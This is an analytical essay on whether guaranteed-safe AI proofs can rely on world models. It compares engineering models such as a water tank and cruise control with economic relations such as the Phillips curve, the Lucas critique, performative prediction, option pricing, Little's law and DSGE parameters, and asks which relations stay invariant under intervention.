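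Lee makes the related point that scientists judge a model by how well it fits the object, whereas engineers judge an object by how well it fits the model. If a chip doesn't behave like its design, for example, engineers discard the chip and keep the design.

The blocked outlet tests both views. As Cartwright would expect, the outflow formula held while the outlet was clear and its edges sharp, and failed when debris got in from outside. The water balance is a harder case for Cartwright, because the limit of 15 mm a second held even with the debris in place. Rain through an open roof would break this limit, which could be taken to mean that it needs shielding too, but the balance holds again once the engineer adds the rain to the inflow. Debris has no such simple fix, because the outflow formula doesn't give the new value of C. Cartwright's account therefore seems right about predictions and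 constitutive relations, but less convincing about the conservation law.

Lee's contrast between scientists and engineers applies to this repair. A scientist might study how debris collects and work out how C varies over a year. An engineer fits a strainer, which keeps C within its old interval and makes the old model correct again. In practice, engineers change models as well as objects. Simulator builders fit their model to an existing aircraft, and the brake researchers widened their predicted set after altering the brake. Still, being able to change the object is a large advantage for anyone who wants a guarantee, because the builder can choose a machine that a short equation describes.

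### Whether physics is complete enough

Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that physics can support proofs about the world. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for a theorem prover to work from, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough even if the rules existed. Their examples come mostly from biology. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells. In 2024 Google scientists published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

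In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, a message to a mailing list on guaranteed-safe AI, Omohundro (2024) reported much misunderstanding about the state of physics and its relation to engineering models. Jobst Heitzig replied with the more basic worry that if every model is wrong to some extent, it is unclear what is being guaranteed.

Defenders cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience. Experiments have explored energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise regard current theories as completely accurate in certain domains, and propose that the safety specification forbid an AI system from moving things outside those domains. Defenders also point out that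 engineers can design systems to make proofs about them possible, and that a proof does not require a simulation, as with the energy bound on the car's speed.

Carroll's argument gives engineers good reason to expect no new force in the tank's outlet pipe, but it does not help them find the discharge coefficient, C. Nobody derives C from the Standard Model. Each branch of engineering has its own approximations, which engineers adjust to measurements at their own scale. Where the approximations are poor, engineers build in extra strength.

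The objection about starting conditions is weak for some systems and strong for others. A full tank holds about 10²⁹ molecules, but the engineer needs to know only the level, because the molecules' detailed arrangement makes no measurable difference to the outflow. Nobody has a comparably short list of things to measure for predicting whether a new molecule will poison a person. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose inferring those facts from data, with a cautious allowance for what remains unknown.

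### Sound abstraction

An engineer who replaces 10²⁹ molecules with one number is using an abstraction. Level 4 in the ranking of world models requires the abstraction to be sound, a condition with an exact mathematical form. Let x be the complete physical state of the tank, F(x) the state ten seconds later, and a(x) the set of simplified descriptions that fit x. Let G give every description that the model allows ten seconds after any of the descriptions it starts from. The abstraction is sound if, for every x,

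a(F(x)) ⊆ G(a(x))

If we let the real tank run and then describe its state, we never get a result that the model had excluded. Dalrymple and colleagues state this condition for probabilistic systems and write it as f∘a ⪯ a∘g, with each side read from left to right.

Suppose the description is "between 1.20 and 1.21 m" and the valve is fully open. With C anywhere from 0.57 to 0.63, the model allows levels between 1.197 and 1.221 m ten seconds later. A tank with a clear outlet and C = 0.6 that starts at 1.204 m reaches 1.208 m, which is within that range. With the blocked outlet it reaches 1.232 m, which is above the range, so the abstraction is not sound for a tank in which debris can collect.

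Conformance testing checks the same relation on a finite set of recordings, whereas a world model at level 4 needs a proof of it from fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, would reach level 4 or 5. That seems too high for aircraft models, which depend partly on measured relations that experts have examined and so are closer to level 3. The FAA asks simulator builders to compare their simulators with flight data, not to derive lift from particle physics.

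For a model that may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, which also goes some way to answering Heitzig. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, then the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this is about 37%. A useful guarantee over a long period therefore needs a very small ε, and somebody has to justify the figure. For a machine, they can point to a long record of tests in conditions like those it is used in, and to a physical reason to think that the untested conditions in between are no different.

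### How far the second step holds

According to the second step of the argument for staying close to physics, engineers trust plant models because of physical law, identification and validation. This is largely right for machines, but it leaves out design. The proof for the tank holds in practice partly because someone fits a strainer, limits the supply pipe and compares the level with the equation every few seconds. The step also does not imply that engineers deduce their models from fundamental physics.

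The correction matters for the third step, the claim that social models have no comparable basis. Held-out data, conformance checks and monitors do not depend on physics. A bank could fit a model of withdrawals to nine years of records, test it on the tenth, and raise an alarm whenever withdrawals fell outside the predicted set. The lack of comparable laws is a problem for the bank only if success in the tenth year is a poor guide to the eleventh. That depends on whether any part of the model would still hold after conditions changed, as the water balance did when the outlet blocked.

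## Why laws survive intervention and statistical regularities often do not

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain which relations economists should look for. Suppose somebody tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal. The curve may be very accurate, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed. But it depends on the condition of every working part, so a fault in any one can make it wrong. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold after such a fault, because each describes one part of the mechanism whatever the other parts do. Haavelmo called this property autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. A relation has more autonomy the more changes in the rest of the system it would survive.

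Philosophers now usually speak of invariance. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalization invariant if it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. For a controller, these changes include interventions, which set a quantity from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. A controller intervenes whenever it moves a valve or throttle. A relation that held while people only watched the system may therefore fail once the controller starts to use it.

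### A perfect fit that fails

The cruise control car shows how badly this can go. The car has a friction coefficient b of 50, and its controller sets the engine force to u = 500 · (10 − v), where v is the speed. Suppose an analyst receives a log of engine force and speed from a drive over hills but doesn't know that the controller was on.

| Road | Push from the slope (newtons) | Engine force (newtons) | Settled speed (m/s) |
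|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill | −1,000 | 1,364 | 7.3 |
| Flat | 0 | 455 | 9.1 |
| Downhill | 1,000 | −455 | 10.9 |

Every reading lies exactly on the line v = 10 − u/500, so the analyst concludes that more engine force makes the car slower. If the analyst then disconnects the controller and applies a steady 1,000 newtons on a flat road, the line predicts 8 metres per second, but the car reaches 20, as the force balance u = b·v predicts. The line is just the controller's rule rearranged, so it stops holding when the controller is off. Testing the line on new logs from the same car with the controller on would not have exposed the mistake, because they would also have fitted perfectly.

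Haavelmo described the same error in banking. In his example, banks raise interest rates whenever lending exceeds saving, and the excess lending also pushes prices up, so the records show interest rates and prices rising together. A government that raised rates in order to raise prices would fail, because in this model a higher rate discourages borrowing and holds prices down. The form of an equation does not show whether the relation would survive such an intervention, so the economist has to know, or guess, how the records came about.

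This way of reading equations later spread beyond economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* records that the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work underlies much of modern causal modelling, drew on econometricians' practice of treating a causal equation as a claim about a hypothetical experiment.

### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to compare government policies. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons were worthless even when the models forecast well.

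1. The equations of these models describe decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest.
2. People make these decisions in the light of what they expect about future prices, incomes and taxes.
3. Their expectations depend on the policy in force, because the policy affects those prices, incomes and taxes.
4. A change of policy therefore changes how people decide, and with it the equations.

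An economist who estimates the equations under one policy and then simulates another is using equations that the new policy would alter.

A small example shows the consequences. Suppose that, in percent,

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5)

Expected inflation affects actual inflation because workers and firms who expect prices to rise build the rise into their own wages and prices. Over a period in which everyone expects 2% inflation, actual inflation is 1% in years with 7% unemployment, 2% in years with 5% unemployment, and 3% in years with 3% unemployment. A government looking at these records could easily conclude that by accepting 3% inflation it can keep unemployment at 3% permanently.

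The table follows two ways of acting on that conclusion, assuming that people expect whatever inflation they saw in the previous period.

| Period | Expected inflation if actual inflation stays at 3% | Resulting unemployment | Expected inflation if unemployment stays at 3% | Resulting inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

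The trade-off between inflation and unemployment lasts for one period. After that, 3% inflation leaves unemployment at 5%, and holding unemployment at 3% adds a point to inflation every period. Getting inflation back from 6% to 2% would then take four periods of 7% unemployment.

The equation at the start held throughout, but the simpler relation inflation = 4.5 − 0.5 × unemployment failed because it follows from that equation only while people expect 2% inflation. The assumption about how people form expectations could also fail. If the government announced its plan and everyone believed it, they would expect 3% inflation at once and unemployment would never fall.

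Lucas's own model gives a reason for the slope of the curve to change as well as its position. Sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, they cannot tell whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are going up. They treat a share of the surprise as real demand, and produce more accordingly. That share is

τ²/(σ² + τ²)

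where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of unexpected movements in the general level. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, sellers treat 80% of a surprise as real demand. If erratic policy raises σ² to 12, they treat only 25% of it that way, and the same surprise has less than a third of its former effect on output.

The errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by treating the credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy earlier. Lucas calculated that a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though delays in investment would reduce this figure somewhat in practice.

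Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors, so slow changes in behaviour had little effect on the accuracy of forecasts a few months ahead. A bank's model of withdrawals could likewise pass its test on the tenth year of records and still be useless for predicting what customers would do if the bank changed its terms.

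### What happened to the Phillips curve

The Phillips curve, which relates unemployment to inflation, is named after A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 published a study of British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957. In the United States, the trade-off seemed to hold for most of the 1960s. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was about 9%, far from the earlier curve.

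Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued in the late 1960s that permanently higher inflation would not permanently lower unemployment. Humphrey (1986), in *From Trade-offs to Policy Ineffectiveness*, traces how economists revised the Phillips curve, first adding variables to explain its shifts, then adding expected inflation, and finally assuming that people form expectations rationally.

Longer records support the idea that the curve depends on policy. Alogoskoufis and Smith's *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique* examined British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987, and found two major shifts in the wage equations. One came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914, and the other when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. Both events changed how inflation behaved. But the timing alone does not show that they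 caused the shifts, and the oil shocks of the 1970s also raised inflation and unemployment together.

Some evidence points the other way. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve changed policy sharply to bring inflation down, which might be expected to shift the curve. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* found little sign that the change directly affected the curve, at least until 1982, although the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change. The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect a relation to shift, but it is not enough on its own to predict how soon or how far.

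### When a prediction changes what it predicts

In the Lucas critique, a government's policy causes the change. Machine-learning researchers have also studied cases where using a predictive model causes it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, therefore charges the customer more interest, and so makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

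Suppose that the default rate for a group of borrowers, in percent, is 4 + 0.5 × the rate the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 4%, it observes 6%. It retrains its model on the new data, predicts 6% and observes 7%. In the next round it predicts 7% and observes 7.5%. The predictions approach 8%, where prediction and outcome agree. A model that predicts 8% is performatively stable, which means it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining would not change it.

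Retraining does not always settle down in this way. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount, and γ measures how sharply the model's error rises away from its best setting. β limits how fast the slope of the error function can change as the model or the data change. In the bank's case, with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. It is 0.5, so the distance from the stable point halves with each round. If ε were 1.2, the predictions would run 4%, 8.8%, 14.6%, 21.5% and keep rising.

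Some systems have no stable prediction. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Repeated retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could behave like this if drivers avoided every road with a forecast of congestion and crowded onto every road without one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of gradually updating algorithms converges to stability however the data change in response to the predictions. In the traffic case, the stable result could only be a mixture of forecasts, because no single forecast is stable.

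A stable prediction is accurate, but it can still lead to harm. At the bank's stable point the prediction is exact, but the default rate is 8%, twice what it would be if the prediction had no effect on defaults. The model would therefore fail a safety specification that capped defaults at 5%.

The theory also depends on an invariance. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. People may react to the model, but how they react must not change. If borrowers learn from experience, or a rival bank opens, the same prediction may produce a different default rate next year.

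Similar loops arise when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reviews findings that repeating this training can make the models degenerate, and that adding fresh or accumulated human data can stabilise them.

### The formula that traders used

An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price on or before a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a mathematical method for pricing options. The only input that is hard to measure is the asset's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates.

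The formula did not fit the market at first. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, call options traded at 30–40% above the prices it gave, according to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*. A trader who had hired Scholes and Merton telephoned Scholes to say that the model was a joke. Scholes checked the figures and stood by them, and the trader began to sell the overpriced options.

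Other traders compared options by using the formula to work out the volatility that each price implied. In the theory, all options on the same share with the same expiry date imply the same volatility, so traders bought options with a low implied volatility and sold those with a high one. Their trades narrowed the differences. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, reports that by the second half of the 1970s the remaining discrepancies were economically insignificant. The market also came closer to the formula's assumptions. For example, the theory assumes that traders can borrow freely, and regulators allowed market makers to borrow the full cost of a hedge as long as it stayed close to the theoretical ratio.

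In the 1980s institutional investors used the same theory to protect their shareholdings through portfolio insurance, which required them to sell more as prices fell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% and futures on the S&P 500 index lost 29% (MacKenzie, 2006, *An Engine, Not a Camera*). Under the formula's assumption about price movements, the probability of that fall in futures was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. If the insurers' selling deepened the crash, use of the theory helped to falsify one of its assumptions. Since the crash, options that should imply the same volatility under the theory have persistently implied different ones.

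It is hard to say how much of this history the formula caused. The new exchange brought standard contracts and competition between professional traders just as the formula appeared, and either could have lowered prices. Nobody knows how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Crashes may also have always been possible, and traders may only have learned in 1987 to charge for the risk, though MacKenzie argues that option prices changed too much for this to explain fully. Even under that explanation, a relation that had passed its statistical tests for about a decade failed when the traders whose behaviour produced it learned about a risk.

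### Goodhart's law and ordinary drift

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. This original form of Goodhart's law overlaps with the Lucas critique. The better-known version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Her version applies when people pursue the measure instead of what it was supposed to indicate.

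Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a good example. MacKenzie and Bamford describe how rating agencies published the software they used to rate bundles of mortgages and other debts. Banks could then search for the highest-yielding bundle that would still earn a top rating, which in practice meant the riskiest one. For securities based on subprime mortgages, default rates were around a hundred times those assumed in one agency's 2006 model. MacKenzie and Bamford consider the assumptions defensible given earlier experience, and argue that gaming the ratings made it possible to build securities that violated them.

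A planner that searches through thousands of plans for one that passes a safety check will similarly tend to find situations where the world model behind the check is too optimistic. This can happen with a model of a tank as well as a model of a mortgage.

| Effect | What disturbs the relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distribution shift | An event that would have happened without the model | Debris blocks the tank's outlet |
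| Lucas critique | People revise their expectations when policy changes | Workers come to expect 3% inflation |
| Performative prediction | Decisions based on a prediction alter the outcome | Higher interest leads to more defaults |
| Goodhart's law | Somebody optimises the measure itself | Banks fill top-rated securities with risky debts |

Different kinds of shift need different remedies. After an ordinary shift, such as a recession the bank did not cause, retraining on new data may be enough. When the shift is performative, meaning that the model's own predictions caused it, each retrained model changes the data again. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) therefore addresses the separate problem of detecting whether a model's predictions caused a drift in its data.

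### Degrees of invariance

Physical relations can fail under intervention too. Haavelmo's pedal curve is one example. Another is the car brake, where the pressure left its predicted range after researchers doubled a controller gain. A spring stretched too far also stops pulling in proportion to its extension. The distinction between relations that survive intervention and those that fail is therefore not the same as the distinction between physics and social science.

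Woodward, in *Laws and Explanation in Biology*, rejects the traditional division of generalizations into laws and accidents and proposes a scale instead. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of an equation in which a plant's height depends on the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation is not a law of nature, and it fails when the plant gets far too much water, but within a limited range it can correctly predict the effect of adding water or fertiliser.

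A safety proof requires a relation to be invariant only under the actions the controller can take and the disturbances the proof allows. The tank's discharge coefficient met this requirement while the outlet was clear. A social relation could meet it too, if somebody could state its limits and keep the system inside them.

Keeping a system within the conditions where its model holds is harder when people are part of the system. An engineer can keep debris out of a pipe with a strainer, but a government cannot easily stop workers from noticing inflation. Water has no expectations about the controller, so the tank would behave the same way if the engineer published the proof. Publishing a trading rule or credit score, however, gives people a reason to change what they do.

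### Modelling the reaction

A model can also include people's reactions. Haavelmo noted that a demand curve that shifts with every purchase may become stable once the economist includes the buyer's past purchases and prices. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who alter their reported circumstances to lower their predicted risk, with larger changes being harder to make. When changes were hard enough to make, the paper's convergence condition held and retraining converged despite the manipulation.

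Lucas proposed something similar for governments. Economists would estimate how behavioural constants depend on the policy rule instead of treating them as fixed. The method requires a rule that people know and understand. When policymakers make a series of unannounced decisions with no settled pattern, people learn about the change only gradually, and economists cannot reliably predict the response. For the same reason, people's responses to an AI system would be easier to predict if it followed a published, stable rule than if it invented a new kind of plan for every case.

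Institutions sometimes use such reactions deliberately. The Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between the buyer and seller of every exchange-traded option in the United States, adopted a family of models in which extreme price movements are common. MacKenzie and Bamford say it did so to make such movements less likely. A pessimistic model can thus be useful when it makes people careful enough to prevent the events it predicts.

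Each of these methods still requires invariance, but in how people respond. Haavelmo's buyer must respond to past prices in a regular way, Perdomo's borrowers must react to the same model in the same way as before, and Lucas's households must adjust to a new rule as they did to earlier ones.

### Impossible or hard to find

Invariant social relations may still exist. Haavelmo thought economists could learn this only by looking for them. Lucas's argument itself depends on one stable relation, that people take their expectations into account when they decide. Without that premise, it would give no reason to expect the Phillips curve to shift as it did. Economists have since looked for more durable relations in people's preferences and in technology, but they disagree about whether those are stable.

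A long record of good predictions is weak evidence of invariance. The pedal curve, the Phillips curve of the 1960s and the option formula before 1987 all fitted well, but in each case the fit depended on conditions that somebody could change. Finding a relation that holds up better under intervention takes a theory of what produced the record, and preferably evidence from occasions when somebody intervened. Such occasions are rare in economics, where a central bank cannot repeat October 1979 with a different policy. An engineer, by contrast, can refill a tank and open the outlet again the same afternoon.

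It is hard to predict when a statistical relation will shift. Many forecasters in the 1970s expected the Phillips curve to hold, but it shifted. After 1979 there was good reason to expect another shift, yet Blanchard found little sign of one for at least two years. This difficulty matters more for a guarantee than for ordinary policy advice, because a government can revise its view of the curve after a bad decade, but a safety proof needs the limits of each relation before the system acts.

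## What models of economies and institutions rest on

The water tank model combined an exact balance with one measured coefficient. Economists also have exact relations, some of which hold whatever people decide to do. A safety proof is difficult because these relations leave much undetermined, and it is unclear whether anyone can measure the rest as reliably as an outlet's coefficient.

### Every payment is someone's receipt

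Take an economy with no foreign trade, in which firms pay out everything they earn as wages. The government spends 26 and taxes wages at 20%. Households spend 60% of their after-tax income and keep the rest as money. A year's payments then look like this, with a minus sign for money going out.

| | Households | Firms | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | −24 | +24 | | 0 |
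| Government spending | | +26 | −26 | 0 |
| Wages | +50 | −50 | | 0 |
| Taxes | −10 | | +10 | 0 |
| New money issued and held | −16 | | +16 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row sums to zero because every payment is someone else's receipt. Each column sums to zero because income a sector does not spend has to go somewhere, here into households' money holdings. If households started the year with 100, they end it with 116. Economists call a model stock-flow consistent when it tracks all payments and holdings in this way. Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie set out a general framework for such models in 2007, and *Endogenous Money in a Coherent Stock-flow Framework* describes the aim as ensuring that every flow comes from somewhere and goes somewhere.

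The table rules out some outcomes. The government's deficit of 16 equals the households' saving of 16, so no policy can balance the budget while households go on saving, just as a tank can't fill while its valve is shut.

But suppose the government raises the tax rate to 30%. The accounts balance under each of the following responses.

| What households do | Output | Tax revenue | Deficit (equal to saving) |
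|---|---|---|---|
| Keep spending 24 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| Keep spending 60% of income after tax | 44.8 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Take fright and spend only 40% | 36.1 | 10.8 | 15.2 |

A safety specification that capped the deficit at 13 would hold in the first two cases and fail in the third. To choose among the three cases, an economist needs a rule for how households spend, which plays the same role in this model as the discharge coefficient does in the tank model.

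Accounting can sometimes determine where output settles if we add an assumption about how households behave. If households eventually stop adding to their money, taxes must equal government spending. With spending of 26 and a tax rate of 20%, output then settles at 26/0.2 = 130, whatever share of their income households spend before that. The tank's level settles in a similar way, because a higher level pushes more water out. But the accounts don't require households to stop saving. If they always save 40%, as in the first table, output stays at 50.

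The accounting identity also has no counterpart to the limit of 15 mm a second on how fast the tank's water can rise. When a bank lends 1,000, it credits the borrower's account with 1,000 and records that the borrower owes 1,000. The books balance however fast the bank lends, so the identity does not limit how fast credit can grow in a boom.

*Stock-flow Consistent Macroeconomic Models*, a survey of the approach, reports that models combining these accounts with the rest of the economy were particularly successful in predicting the recession of 2007–9. This is some evidence that the accounts help modellers notice what matters, such as a sector whose debts keep growing. But the accounting identities would have held even without a recession, so the prediction also relied on a judgement that households could not or would not keep borrowing.

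### A law for queues

Little's law is closer to what an engineer would want, because it is a theorem about things people do and it needs no assumption about why they do them. Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, states it as

L = λ·W

where L is the average number of customers in a system over time, λ is the rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one stays.

Little and Graves (2008) explain Little's law with a wine cellar. The owner buys about eight bottles a month and wants to know how long they stay in the cellar on average, but she keeps no record of when she drinks them. If the cellar holds 160 bottles on average, 100 months add up to 16,000 bottle-months of storage. She bought about 800 bottles in that time, so a bottle stayed about 20 months on average. The only error comes from bottles that were already there at the start or are still there at the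 end, and its share of the total shrinks as the period gets longer.

The argument works whichever bottle she opens first and whether or not she drinks more at Christmas. Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) states that the law holds for any pattern of arrivals, any distribution of service times, any number of servers and any order of service, as long as the system is stable.

A hospital could use Little's law in a proof. If ten patients an hour come to an emergency department and stay three hours on average, there are 30 patients in the department on average. To bring that down to 24, an AI scheduling system must cut the average stay to 2.4 hours, whatever order patients are treated in. However, if shorter stays attract more patients and arrivals rise to 12.5 an hour, the department is back to 30. The law still holds, but the scheduler has changed the arrival rate.

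The law also concerns averages, and harm often happens in the exceptions. An average stay of three hours could mean that every patient stays three hours, or that nine in ten stay one hour and the tenth stays 21. The stability condition excludes some of the cases that matter most. In a bank run, customers arrive faster than the bank can pay them and the queue keeps growing, so there is no long-run average for the law to describe. To prove it could cope, a bank would first have to establish stability, which means bounding how many customers come.

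### What a factory cannot do without

Economies also have physical limits. A steelworks cannot make steel without iron, whatever its managers expect inflation to be. During the Covid-19 pandemic, *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) used limits of this kind to forecast how a lockdown would affect the British economy.

Their model divides the economy into 55 industries and advances one day at a time. An industry's output on a given day is the smallest of three amounts: what its available workers can make, what its stocks of inputs allow, and what its customers have ordered. Stocks follow a balance like the tank's, in which tomorrow's stock is today's plus deliveries minus use. Shortages can therefore spread from suppliers to customers, and falling orders can spread from customers to suppliers.

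The hard part is deciding which inputs an industry needs. National accounts list restaurants among the suppliers of steelmakers, presumably because of canteens and client lunches. Closing restaurants would therefore stop steel production in the strictest standard model, which requires every input in fixed proportion, while the loosest lets any input replace any other, so restaurant meals could make up for a shortage of iron. Pichler and colleagues had 30 industry analysts rate whether production could continue for two months without each input, and in their model only a shortage of critical inputs halts production.

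On 21 May 2020 they released a forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions and financial firms had been a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England had forecast a fall of 30%.

This is an impressive result, and Pichler and colleagues then checked whether the forecast had been accurate for the right reasons. They ran 30 versions of the model, combining six estimates of how many workers the lockdown would idle with five assumptions about inputs. With the labour estimate closest to their original one, the model gave a contraction about as mild as the median forecast when inputs were freely replaceable, and one of about 50% when every input was essential. The versions based on the analysts' ratings came much closer to the actual contraction. By this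 comparison, input shortages account for roughly five of the 22 percentage points, and lost labour and lost demand for the rest. The choice of labour estimate generally affected the results more than the assumptions about inputs did.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that their estimate succeeded through a mixture of skill and luck. In their rush, they had used a list of essential industries based on Italian rules, which were stricter than the British ones. Many British firms then closed although no rule required it, so this list fitted better than one based on British rules would have.

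The forecasts for individual industries were off by about 14 percentage points on average, and a revised version reduced this to about 12. The revised model correctly predicted that cement and plaster production would recover along with construction, which buys almost half of its output. It put car production at around 63% of its earlier level, when the true figure was slightly above 20%, and air transport at around 50%, when it was 3%. In both cases real output was lower than the modelled constraints allowed. One would expect forecasts based on physical limits to err in this direction, because a steelworks can't run without iron but may stand idle even when iron is plentiful.

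Production limits are therefore useful in a proof as upper bounds. For example, an AI system that plans vaccine deliveries can be held to what the factories can make. The limits are much less useful as lower bounds, and even the upper bounds depend on the analysts' ratings. In one simulation, an 80% loss of labour in repair and installation, an industry that makes up less than half a percent of the economy, cut total output by about half. If the analysts had overrated the need for repairs over a month, the simulation would greatly overstate the loss. The ratings also apply only for a short time, because a factory that can run for two months without consultants or spare parts may not be able to do so for a year.

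### Tastes and technology

None of the relations so far explains how people choose. The most ambitious attempt to find something stable in those choices is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which many central banks use. It typically contains a representative household that plans its work and spending to get the most satisfaction over time, firms that maximise profit, and random shocks that disturb both. Its constants, which economists call deep parameters, describe tastes, such as how much the household values next year compared with this one, and technology, such as how much capital contributes to production.

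Deep parameters are meant to stay fixed when policy changes, unlike the Phillips curve. A new policy may change people's expectations, but it should not change how much they like leisure or how a machine works. If the parameters do stay fixed, an economist can use them to work out what people would choose under the new policy, and so escape the Lucas critique. The parameters would then be the economy's constitutive relations, measured once and used under many conditions.

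Hurtado's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* examines whether the parameters of such models stay fixed. It re-estimates a standard model, published by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters in 2007, on American data from successive 20-year periods between 1948 and 2011.

| Parameter | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Response of labour supply to the real wage | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| Habit, the pull of past spending on present spending | 0.47 | 0.77 |
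| Share of capital in production | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Share of firms that cannot freely reset their price in a given quarter | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The estimates of the labour response vary almost sevenfold, while the engineer's whole interval for the tank's C ran from 0.57 to 0.63. The last row means that the average time between free price changes ranges from under two quarters to almost six. Some other parameters moved less, and the intervals around the lowest and highest estimates of the rate at which households discount the future overlapped. Hurtado presents the exercise as suggestive and points to other economists' formal statistical tests, which found breaks in many of the same parameters.

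Drift would matter less if the model's policy advice stayed the same. To check this, Hurtado simulated a 1970s central bank that had the modern model but only the data available up to each year. With data to 1967, the model implied that a cut in interest rates would raise output by about 2.5% for each extra point of inflation, averaged over three years. With data to 1973, after the Federal Reserve had loosened policy, the figure was 1.4%. An old-fashioned Phillips curve estimated on the same data deteriorated in much the same way. So much else happened in those years that the looser policy may not have caused the shift. Whatever the cause, the estimate changed just when anyone relying on the model needed it to be stable.

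Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, used a more demanding method, in which the people in the model take into account that a parameter can drift. They found that firms' prices became less rigid as inflation rose in the late 1960s and 1970s, and more rigid as it fell afterwards. This makes sense because a firm loses more by leaving its price unchanged when other prices are rising. It also means that the supposed constant is partly a response to policy. They acknowledge that they had only 184 quarterly observations, let one parameter move at a time, and did not allow for changes in the size of the shocks, which can look like drift.

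Even if these parameters were constant, economists might not be able to measure them. McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, generated artificial data from the Smets–Wouters model and then tried to recover the parameters they had used. Many of the estimates were badly wrong, even though the model was correct for these data and the estimation procedure had up to 275 years of them. The engineer, by contrast, estimated C to within about 1% from five readings, ignoring the flow meter's error.

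They then deliberately mislabelled the data, for example by giving the model hours worked in place of inflation and investment in place of hours worked. The fit often got only slightly worse, and in a large share of cases it improved, even on data held back from the fitting. In the tank example, swapping the two columns of readings would make the implied C triple between the first reading and the last, so the error would be obvious. Because the economic model fits mislabelled data so easily, its fit to the real data is only weak evidence for it. McDonald and Shalizi tested only one model, and they note that its rivals may have the same problem.

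### Forecasts against outcomes

The forecasting record of DSGE models is disputed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez mention a good record, even compared with the judgement of central bank staff. McDonald and Shalizi consider it well established that the models forecast badly, and that vector autoregressions, which predict each series from recent values of all the series, do much better. Both pairs rely on other people's studies. One of those studies, by Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak, attributed the poor forecasts to good monetary policy. McDonald and Shalizi are plainly sceptical of this explanation, but it is reasonable. A cruise control that works well leaves only small, irregular changes in speed, which are hard to predict even with a perfect model of the car. If this explanation is right, a poor forecast is weaker evidence against a model than it appears, and a steady economy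 offers few chances to test one.

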